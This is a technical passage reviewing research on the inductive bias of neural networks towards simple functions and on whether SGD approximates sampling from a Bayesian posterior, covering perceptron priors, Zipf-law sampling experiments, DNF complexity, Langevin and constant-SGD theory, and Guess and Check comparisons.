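Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that this holds for any number n of input bits. If t is the number of inputs on which a perceptron without a threshold returns 1, then

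P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. All 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t. If we flip every input bit that has a negative weight, the perceptron returns 1 exactly when the weights on the active bits have a larger total size than the negative weights. So t is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size exceeds that of the negative subset. There are 2ⁿ subsets, their totals almost surely all differ, and each is the negative subset for exactly one pattern of signs, so t takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 once.

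With seven bits, every t from 0 to 127 therefore has probability 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, t would lie between 47 and 81 more than 99% of the time, compared with 27% for the perceptron. The constant function 0 is the only one with t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 for t = 1, so each has probability 1/896 on average. Near t = 64, many more functions share the 1/128 for each t. Individual functions with lopsided outputs, or *low entropy*, are thus far more probable on average than balanced ones.

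A lopsided function is also simple in one sense, because a short formula can list its exceptions. But a balanced function can be simple too, such as "return the first bit", which is a very short rule with t = 64. When Mingard and colleagues sampled seven-bit perceptrons, they found a further preference for simple functions among those with the same t. The strength of this preference depended on whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution, although the theorem about t holds for both. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

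### The simplicity-bias bound

A more general argument covers almost any network. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied to neural networks a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps of many kinds:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound rests on the same construction as the coding theorem, which turns probabilities into codewords. Suppose that a program of c bits describes the network's architecture and the way to draw its weights, rounded to some finite precision. A computer with this program can go through all the weight settings, add up P(f) for each function, and reserve a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits for it. Anyone who has the program and the codeword can reconstruct f. It follows that, apart from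 a small constant,

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c,

and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b = c. A function that comes up once in a million draws, for example, has a description of about 20 bits plus c.

The bound is informative only if c is small compared with K(f). No seven-bit function needs much more than the 128 bits of its table, and a description of the network could easily take as many, so the proven bound may exclude nothing for these functions. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when K(f) is large enough. They add that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well in small systems.

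The bound also does not show that a network is biased, because a network that gave every function the same probability, 2^(−128), would satisfy it. The perceptron theorem is narrower, but it proves that a bias exists.

No program can compute K, because of the halting problem, so experimenters usually substitute *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, on which some common file compressors build. An algorithm reads the table from left to right and cuts it into phrases, ending each phrase as soon as it differs from everything earlier. The fewer the phrases, the lower the complexity. The table 0101…01 has few phrases, while a table of coin flips has many. The constant a corrects for the scale of the substitute. But a compressor detects only certain regularities, so a table that looks random but is generated by a short program has low K and high Lempel–Ziv complexity.

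Since the bound is an upper limit, a function can be simple and still improbable. The perceptron cannot compute the parity of two bits, so parity has P(f) = 0 there, despite its short program. Functions far below the bound seldom turn up in random draws because there are few of them. At most 2^k functions have a shortest program of k bits. If each of these is at least 2^20 times less probable than 2^(−k), their total probability is at most 2^(−20). Summing over about 130 values of k gives at most about one draw in 8,000. A random draw therefore usually gives a function whose probability is near the bound, but a particular target function may still be far below it.

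### Sampling seven-bit networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on networks with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output bit. They drew up to 10¹⁰ settings of the weights and recorded the function each time. If all functions were equally likely, hardly any would have come up twice. Instead, some came up again and again, and the frequencies closely followed *Zipf's law*, by which the probability of a function is inversely proportional to its rank:

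P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸).

Here r is 1 for the most common function, 2 for the next, and so on. The most common function should make up about 1.1% of all draws. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws covers only the first eight or so orders of magnitude, so the rest of the range is extrapolated.

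All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The constant functions are the most probable in this network too, as Zhang and colleagues found. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw similar correlations with the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and with two measures of how easily a change in the input alters the output.

They also studied how a larger network, a four-layer image classifier with random weights, labelled 1,000 photographs. There are too many possible labellings to count repeats, so they approximated each labelling's probability. This estimate correlated strongly with the *critical sample ratio*, the share of images that lie close to a boundary between labels. The result extends the finding to a realistic architecture, but its measure of simplicity has little to do with program length.

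### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability in untrained networks does not show that the bias helps trained networks generalise, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. A proper test would change the bias while keeping the architecture fixed. This is difficult with ReLU networks because their prior barely changes with the spread of the weights.

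The prior of a network of *tanh* units depends on the spread of its weights. The tanh function squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights have a small spread, similar inputs get similar outputs. With a large spread, a slight difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Physicists call this the *chaotic regime*. In their 2025 experiments, Mingard and colleagues drew the weights of ten-layer tanh networks from normal distributions with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8, and took 10⁸ samples for each σ. The preference for simple functions weakened as σ increased.

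The effect of this preference on learning depends on how it compares with the number of functions available, which grows roughly as 2^K with the complexity K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. The networks with σ = 1 came close to this. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions with K = 120 are together 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as those with K = 20.

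The networks with σ = 8 were in this position, and almost every function drawn was complex. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions would come up about once in 30 trillion draws.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target function. When the target was simple, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than those with σ = 1. The σ = 8 networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the most common result for σ = 1 was typically simpler than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex. In a variant with 100 training labels, 10,000 samples with σ = 8 contained no solution with a Lempel–Ziv complexity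 below about 70, and 10,000 samples with σ = 1 contained none above it.

The same pattern appeared in networks that classified small images. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 of everyday objects until they made no errors on the training set. Test error rose with σ and with the number of layers, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When a quarter or half of the digits had wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of σ = 1 shrank.

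A larger σ changes both the prior and the course of training, because SGD starts from the initial weights. But a calculation using only the prior and the labels predicted quite well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This makes the prior the likelier cause, at least in the seven-bit system.

The bias therefore depends on the architecture and the weight initialisation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts a broader result from Teney and colleagues (2024), who found that most of an untrained network's weight space computes functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but need not be. According to Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), the extreme case is a chaotic tanh network of infinite depth, which has a uniform prior and so would have no preference for simple functions.

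### Which kind of simplicity

Lempel–Ziv complexity has no particular connection with neural networks. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) found a measure that does by simplifying the network. Their network has a single hidden layer, and each weight in its first layer is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit then computes the AND of some input bits, negating those whose weight is −1. The output unit computes the OR of the hidden units and may negate the result.

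Each setting of the weights thus represents a formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an OR of ANDs. The DNF complexity of a function is the smallest number of input bits, counting repetitions, that such a formula needs. It equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights the network needs to compute the function. The function that returns 1 only if all seven bits are 1 has a complexity of 7. The parity of two bits has a complexity of 4, since its formula is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". The parity of k bits has a complexity of k · 2^(k−1), or 448 for seven bits.

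Parity has high DNF complexity, although it has a short program and a small circuit. DNF complexity resembles a circuit prior more than Solomonoff's prior, because it counts connections in a circuit. But it allows the circuit only two levels, and a two-level circuit for parity must be very large.

Mingard reports that when the group sampled this network with four input bits, all but 631 of the 65,536 functions appeared in 10⁸ draws. The constant functions were the most common, and functions with short formulas were generally far more common than those with long ones. Yet parity functions were rarer than other functions of the same DNF complexity. The theory for large n explains part of this. For the parity of k bits, −log₂ P(f) grows in proportion to k · 2^(n−1). For a function that returns 1 on exactly t inputs, it grows no faster than t · (4/3)ⁿ. With k = 1, parity just returns the first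 bit, so its formula contains only that bit. A function with one exceptional input needs a formula containing all n bits, yet it is much more probable when n is large enough. DNF complexity suits the network better than a general-purpose compressor does, since it follows from the architecture, but the prior also favours lopsided outputs beyond what DNF complexity accounts for.

This affects learning. On seven-bit inputs, a sampler that approximates Bayesian inference with the discrete network eventually learned the parity of up to four bits. It never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven bits, however many labels it had, and for seven bits more labels made it worse. This is probably because changing any one bit changes the parity of all seven, so the known inputs most similar to an unknown one all have the opposite label. A learner that tends to give similar inputs similar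 outputs will therefore predict the wrong label.

### How close is this to Solomonoff's prior?

The prior of a randomly initialised network and Solomonoff's prior both give more weight to simpler functions, and the weight falls roughly exponentially with complexity. Mingard and colleagues note this qualitative similarity and suggest that the formal results about the optimality of Solomonoff induction may be worth exploring. Sterkenburg, who discusses their suggestion as a test case, finds the experimental result interesting and possibly significant, and he grants that they word their hopes cautiously. But he doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to regard the network prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's.

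One of his reasons is that every probability distribution favours short descriptions in some code, because a code can give each function f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, which is shortest for the most probable functions. Calling a prior biased towards simplicity therefore means little until we name the code. The sampling experiments are still informative because the experimenters took their compressor from earlier work rather than building it from the frequencies they observed. They could have found no correlation, and for a sufficiently chaotic network they would have found almost none. But they established only a bias towards functions that a Lempel–Ziv compressor can shorten, and it would take a further argument to show a bias towards short programs on a universal machine.

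Sterkenburg's other reason is that the optimality results for Solomonoff's prior would not carry over to a network's prior, even if the two were very similar. Those results depend on Solomonoff's prior dominating every computable predictor, which no computable prior, including a network's, can do.

The discrete network allows a more direct test, which does not depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, so if the network prior were equivalent to Solomonoff's, −log₂ P(f) would stay within a constant of K(f) as the number of inputs, n, grows. For parity, the gap keeps growing. Going from 7 to 20 inputs adds only a few bits to the program, since only the number of loop repetitions changes, but −log₂ P(f) is proportional to n · 2^(n−1), which rises from 448 to more than ten million. The result concerns one unusual architecture, with a single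 hidden layer that must double in width for every additional input, and a deeper network might assign parity a higher probability. It does show that a strong bias towards simple functions can coexist with a very large departure from Solomonoff's prior.

Mingard argues that many architectures follow Zipf's law, that a learner needs a prior of roughly this shape to learn efficiently, and that Solomonoff's prior approaches the same shape for large ranks. This shared shape is weak evidence that the priors are alike, because the law describes only how quickly probability falls from one rank to the next, not which function holds which rank. If we shuffled the 2¹²⁸ seven-bit functions at random among the ranks, the curve would not change, but the most probable functions would almost certainly be patternless tables.

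## The argument that SGD samples from a Bayesian posterior

The network prior describes networks before training. To find out how much of its bias remains after training, one can compare two ways of producing a network that fits a training set S: drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit, and running SGD from random starting weights.

### Two probabilities for one function

If a function f matches every label in S, its *Bayesian posterior* is

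P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is again the total prior probability of all functions that fit. P_B(f|S) is a share of volume: of the weight space that fits S, it is the fraction that computes f, with volume measured as for the network prior.

The *SGD probability* of f is

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ′ = f] q(θ′|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ′.

Here θ is the starting weights, θ′ is the final weights, and q(θ′|θ, S) is the probability density that SGD stops at θ′ if it starts at θ and trains on S. This integral measures the size of the *basin of attraction* of f, the region of starting weights from which training leads to f. Most weights in that region compute some function other than f and don't fit the data, so the definitions don't guarantee that the two probabilities match.

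The two-bit perceptron shows how SGD can differ from sampling from the Bayesian posterior. It returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Suppose S contains only the input 10, with the label 1. The weights fit S whenever w₁ is positive, which leaves three possible functions. SGD can change only w₁, because the second input bit is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the loss. If w₁ starts out negative, small steps raise it until it is just above zero, where it is almost certainly smaller in size than w₂. If training continues with the usual loss for classification, w₁ keeps growing and eventually exceeds w₂ in size.

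| Function | Posterior | SGD, stopped at the first fit | SGD, continued indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only on 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Return the first bit | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 only on 10 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The posterior gives the last two functions equal probability. If SGD stops at once, it is three times as likely to end on "1 only on 10" as on the other function, but if it runs long enough, it never ends on "1 only on 10".

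### From the prior to the trained network

The argument that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler starts from the network prior. For common architectures, this prior gives some functions vastly more probability than others and favours simple ones. Conditioning on the data preserves this bias, because the functions that fit keep their relative odds. If SGD ends on each function about as often as the posterior predicts, then training adds little bias of its own, and the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

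Sampling experiments support the claim about the prior, and the posterior follows from the prior by arithmetic. The claim about how often SGD finds each function needs separate evidence. Other researchers had already conjectured that SGD with small steps approximates the posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested this by estimating each function's posterior probability and the probability that SGD finds it. Their answer, given in the paper's subtitle, was "Well, almost". Later experiments have qualified that answer, including some that test the volume hypothesis by sampling networks without gradients.

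### Counting trained networks

All the experiments were binary classification tasks. In the main one, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues stopped training after the first pass through the training set with no classification errors. They then recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and treated this string of labels as the function. They repeated this from new random weights, training between 10,000 and a million networks in most experiments. Their estimate of P_SGD for a given string is the share of networks that produced it.

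Random draws of the weights would almost never fit 10,000 labels, so the researchers estimated P_B another way. If every hidden layer is infinitely wide, the outputs of a random network on any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariances can be calculated from the architecture. A distribution over functions with this property is called a *Gaussian process*. When the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and a target of −1 or +1, the posterior has an exact formula. The researchers drew a million samples from this posterior and rounded each output to a label.

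The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each total, and their two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of the test images, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the average posterior probability of a labelling is below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Yet SGD nearly always finds one of these accurate labellings. The researchers estimate that the posterior probabilities of all the functions that fit the training set span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

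They found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements. For one convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, SGD and the Gaussian process both produced the same labelling of the clothing test set more than 99% of the time. Adding a *max-pooling* layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, raised the probability of the most likely function with one error under both measures. The overlap was smaller for a recurrent network that read film reviews. The functions that both methods found made up 77% of its training runs and 54% of the posterior samples, although these figures come from only 2,200 runs and 26,000 samples.

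### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior depends on the architecture, the starting distribution and the data, but not on the training algorithm. Any effect of the optimiser or the batch size is therefore a departure from Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with four variants of SGD that adapt the step size to each weight. They used *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

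| Optimiser | Examples per batch | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, four times the learning rate | 512 | 2.14% |

The probabilities correlated well with the posterior for all four optimisers, and the paper calls the remaining differences second-order effects. These differences are small relative to the range of possible probabilities, but the highest error in the table is 2.6 times the lowest. The effects also depend on the loss, as larger batches lowered accuracy with cross-entropy but raised it with squared error. Training for 64 more passes after the first error-free one lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the probabilities somewhat closer to the posterior.

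### How much the agreement establishes

A Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, but the trained networks had finite width. The posterior also has no exact formula under cross-entropy loss, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation called *expectation propagation*, which tends to make the probabilities too small. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, multiplying them by 3.6 for the digits, 97 for the radar data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The rescaling doesn't affect the relative probabilities of two functions, but these experiments cannot test whether the absolute values match.

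To check the result without either approximation, they returned to the small network with seven input bits. They drew its weights at random 10¹⁰ times, kept the draws that matched 32 training labels and counted how often each function appeared. These frequencies correlated with those from SGD and were of similar size, though with cross-entropy loss SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. This is good evidence that the agreement is not an artefact of infinite width, at least for a tiny network. The target functions had to be fairly simple, because otherwise too few draws would have matched the labels.

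Infinite width alone does not make gradient descent sample from the posterior either. The *neural tangent kernel* describes how an infinitely wide network changes under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the digit task, the functions found by this idealised training accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior samples and 65.8% of the SGD runs. It missed some functions that were fairly probable under both the posterior and SGD.

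A more serious limitation is that two networks count as computing the same function if they agree on 100 test images, however much they differ on others. A larger test set would separate them, but doubling its size roughly squares the number of training runs needed. This matters for questions such as whether training produces a deceptive model, which might differ from a non-deceptive one only on inputs that a random sample of 100 is very unlikely to contain.

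Because the test set is short, the 913 shared functions also provide far fewer than 913 independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that each image had its own probability of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others, and that a few hard images had by far the highest probabilities. Ten hard images give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, and how likely each labelling is depends almost entirely on the ten images' misclassification probabilities. If SGD and the posterior agree on how hard those ten images are, they will agree on all 1,024 functions. The researchers themselves say this helps explain the strong correlation.

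The tasks were also ones on which agreement was most likely. Measuring a function's probability by counting requires the function to come up repeatedly, which happens only if a few functions dominate. When the researchers replaced 20% of the digit training labels with random ones, those functions dominated less, and SGD matched the posterior less closely. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. The test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. With clean labels but only 1,000 training images, functions found in the posterior sample made up about 40% of the runs with Adagrad. In these cases SGD often ended on functions that are improbable under the posterior.

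Stopping at the first error-free pass is another special choice, as the perceptron shows. This form of P_B also requires that some function match every label. The same words can have several continuations, so a language model cannot predict every next word of a text, and applying P_B to it would require a likelihood that allows for errors.

Finally, the experiments compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale. A million runs cannot be used to measure a probability much below one in a million, and the plots set aside functions that came up fewer than ten times. The direct comparison therefore covers about five orders of magnitude. The researchers conjecture that SGD also follows the posterior over the hundreds of orders of magnitude that remain. Within the measured range, a factor of ten is a small deviation on the plot but can decide the outcome of training. Suppose two functions fit the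 data and have posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%. If SGD favours the less likely one by an extra factor of ten, it will end on that function in 53% of runs.

### Why SGD might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. If the regions of parameter space that compute different functions vary in volume by many orders of magnitude, the larger regions probably also have larger basins of attraction, and other influences on training would have to be enormous to make SGD favor the smaller ones. This would account for the weaker match with random labels, where the volumes differ less. They compare this to the finding that the RNA shapes evolution reaches first are largely those that the most genetic sequences produce, even when other shapes might be fitter. This kind of explanation does not require training to reach a long-run equilibrium, so it suits experiments that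 stop as soon as the network fits the training data.

Alexander Matthews and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior in one setting, linear regression with normally distributed starting weights. When there are more weights than data points, gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the predictions on the training data, and moves them to the values that fit. All other combinations keep their random starting values, which have the same distribution as in the posterior. For the perceptron with squared error and a target of 1, for example, w₁ ends at 1 and w₂ keeps its random starting value.

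The result applies to networks to the extent that their outputs change linearly with the weights during training. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses SGD on linear problems of this kind to compute samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process. Even when SGD has not converged, the samples are close to exact ones, differing mostly at the borders of regions with many data points. But a network that learns new features changes quantities that the linear description treats as constant.

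### Langevin dynamics

A different theoretical argument relies on noise. Let U(θ) be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior density of the weights θ. *Langevin dynamics* moves the weights downhill on U while shaking them at random:

dθ = −∇U(θ) dt + √2 dW,

where dW is random noise of equal strength in every direction. Under mild conditions, the probability of finding the weights at θ eventually becomes proportional to e^(−U(θ)), which is the Bayesian posterior over weights. The probability of each function then equals its posterior probability too.

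If U has several separate valleys, the process can take a very long time, because it must cross between them many times before it visits each in the right proportion. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height in U, so a barrier of height 50 slows crossing by a factor of about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. A computer must also take finite steps. In 2011, Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a practical version that adds artificial noise to SGD. It approaches the exact posterior only as the steps shrink towards zero, and smaller steps make it explore more slowly.

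Ordinary SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in all directions. The learning rate and batch size would then set the *temperature*, or amount of random movement, and only a temperature of 1 would give the ordinary posterior. In real networks, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

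### SGD near a minimum

How much the uneven noise matters can be calculated near a single minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, consider SGD that has already reached a minimum and keeps running at a constant learning rate η. They make four assumptions:

- The noise in the gradient follows a normal distribution.
- The covariance of this noise is constant near the minimum.
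- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

Let A be the matrix of curvatures of the average loss per example, C the covariance of the gradient noise from a single example, b the batch size and N the number of training examples. The weights then settle into a normal distribution around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

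ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C.

The posterior near the minimum is also approximately normal, with covariance A⁻¹/N. For a single weight with curvature a and noise variance c, SGD has the variance ηc/(2ba) and the posterior has 1/(Na). They are equal if

η = 2b / (Nc).

With 10,000 examples and batches of 32, for instance, the right learning rate is 0.0064/c. A higher rate scatters the weights too widely, and a lower one keeps them too close to the minimum.

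With more weights, one learning rate usually can't give every weight its posterior variance. Suppose two weights have independent noise with variances of 1 and 4. The learning rate that minimises the divergence from the posterior gives the first weight 40% of its posterior variance and the second 160%. Mandt and colleagues show that multiplying each gradient by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C removes the mismatch. This is impractical for large networks because the matrix has an entry for every pair of weights.

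Their tests on linear and logistic regression confirm that constant SGD can approximate the posterior well in models with one minimum. Neural networks violate the assumption that the loss is shaped like a bowl. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can leave its function unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions and A has no inverse. The theory also applies only after SGD has reached a minimum. It predicts how widely the weights will scatter there, but not how often SGD will reach that minimum rather than another where the network computes a different function.

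Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop the assumption of a bowl. They use the *local learning coefficient* λ, which describes how fast the volume of good weights near a solution shrinks as the permitted loss ε falls. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a small λ means a lot of room at low loss. They model the late stage of training as slow diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights wander less far than ordinary random motion would take them. In a region where λ is roughly constant, the distribution of the weights then settles at

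p_SGD(w) ∝ e^(−L(w)/D),

where L is the loss and D measures how easily SGD moves around in that region. (This is the form with their friction constant set to 1.) The posterior has a similar exponential form, so it is proportional to the prior density times a power of p_SGD(w) that depends on D. On this account, SGD puts more weight than the posterior on some areas because it cannot reasonably reach others.

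They tested the idea on many small networks trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They approximated the posterior with a version of Langevin sampling and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but the two distributions almost matched after the correction for accessibility. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers chose a length scale in the correction to fit the SGD runs. The theory also assumes that training approaches a steady state, and it doesn't yet cover optimisers such as Adam. Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs at the first error-free pass, which may be long before any steady state, so their results need another explanation, such as the one based on basin size.

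### Comparisons with sampled Bayesian networks

Other researchers have sampled the posterior of finite networks and compared its predictions with those of SGD. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues found that careful sampling gave systematically worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. They could improve the predictions by using a *cold posterior*,

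p_T(w|S) ∝ (p(S|w) p(w))^(1/T),

with a temperature T well below 1. Lowering T sharpens the distribution. At T = 1/2, for example, odds of three to one become nine to one. One of their examples was a 20-layer network that classified small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that SGD samples exactly from the posterior. A Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities that many sampled networks assign to each label. Because the logarithm is concave, the log loss of this averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average log loss. If SGD runs were draws from the same posterior, the Bayesian prediction should therefore do at least as well as the average SGD run.

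However, Wenzel and colleagues used a likelihood that tolerates some errors on the training set, so their posterior differs from P_B, which excludes every function that makes one. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual priors greatly overestimate how noisy the labels are in datasets such as CIFAR-10. A lower temperature may then express researchers' actual belief that having people relabel the same pictures would reveal little. If so, the experiment is evidence against a badly specified posterior more than against the idea that SGD samples from some posterior.

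But in a larger experiment, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) found that networks did not need a cold posterior for near-optimal performance, and that cooling could even hurt. The experiment used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the weights as a particle that rolls across the loss surface and gets a random push at intervals. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the earlier effect to *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. These copies are not independent observations, so the ordinary likelihood no longer describes the data correctly.

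The amount of computation this method needs shows how much ordinary training differs from a procedure designed to sample the posterior. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), some of the sampling chains needed more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10 to converge, whereas SGD typically makes a few hundred. Even so, Sharma and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether the chains had fully explored the posterior. The standard for judging SGD is therefore uncertain for networks of realistic size.

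More recent work focuses on *deep ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights. If each run were a posterior draw, such an ensemble would be a Bayesian average. The 2025 paper compares these ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each member also samples the weights around its own solution. It reports that large enough ensembles of ordinary networks match or beat the Bayesian ones on data like the training data, so the extra local sampling brought no advantage on such data.

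*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that learn from many artificial data sets to make Bayesian predictions for new ones. On data sets of the sizes used in training, ensembles of independently trained networks improved the log probability of the correct answers by 1.7 to 3.1% over their average member. Methods that sampled only around existing solutions removed less of the error. Independent runs of SGD thus reach a variety of solutions that sampling around one of them misses. An ensemble can benefit from that variety even if SGD finds the solutions in proportions very different from those in the posterior.

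## Comparing SGD with sampling that uses no gradients

Mingard and colleagues mainly used a Gaussian process to approximate the Bayesian posterior, but for their smallest network they sampled it directly, by drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the training labels. Each network kept is an exact draw from the posterior. Chiang and colleagues compared this procedure with SGD in 2022 and called it *Guess and Check*. It uses no gradients, so if its networks do as well on new data as those trained with SGD, gradients are not needed to explain why networks generalise.

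### The volume hypothesis and the cost of testing it

Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, the claim that weights that generalise well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If this is true, almost any method that reaches a perfect fit will probably find a network that generalises well, and the optimiser's bias is secondary.

Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a network generalises depends on more than the training set. Suppose we keep the training set but reverse the correct label of every test image. The same weights still fit the training set and fill the same volumes, but those that generalised well now generalise badly. The hypothesis can therefore hold only for suitable targets, and they regard it as a consequence of the network's bias towards simple functions.

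Guess and Check is very slow, so direct tests have used very small training sets. If a single draw fits the training set with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p. Guessing 32 binary labels correctly by tossing a coin takes 2³² attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. For 600 images in ten classes, random guessing would take 10⁶⁰⁰. A network's bias can make p much larger than it is for random guessing, but with few examples it may make p smaller, because a random network often gives every image the same label.

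### Tests with a few dozen images

Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check generalised about as well as SGD and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and attributed both findings to the experimental design.

In their main example, a small convolutional network learned to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using eight images of each. They collected 2,000 networks with each method, all fitting the 16 training images perfectly. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for Guess and Check and 83.6% for SGD. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD's average accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's hardly changed.

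The size of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check because these were ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the predicted label stays the same. The size does affect SGD. With large weights, a network that classifies an image correctly usually does so with an extreme output, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero and SGD nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues to adjust the network even after it classifies every training image correctly.

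Such additional training matters here, as it did for the two-bit perceptron. Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues had usually stopped at the first pass without errors. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found and that already fit all 16 images, average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. But long training doesn't explain the whole difference, because after a single pass, SGD's networks had training losses similar to those of the randomly drawn networks, once rescaled as described below, and still generalised better.

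The finding about width depended on how losses were compared. Enlarging the weights of a ReLU network that makes no errors lowers its loss without changing any label, so a fair comparison has to cancel out the scale of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, then compared networks with similar losses. Peleg and Hein argue that this measure isn't comparable between networks of different widths. They instead divided the output by its steepest slope that they found at any training or test image. The result estimates how far an image lies from the boundary between the two labels. At a fixed loss normalized this way, the accuracy of Guess and Check fell with width instead of rising.

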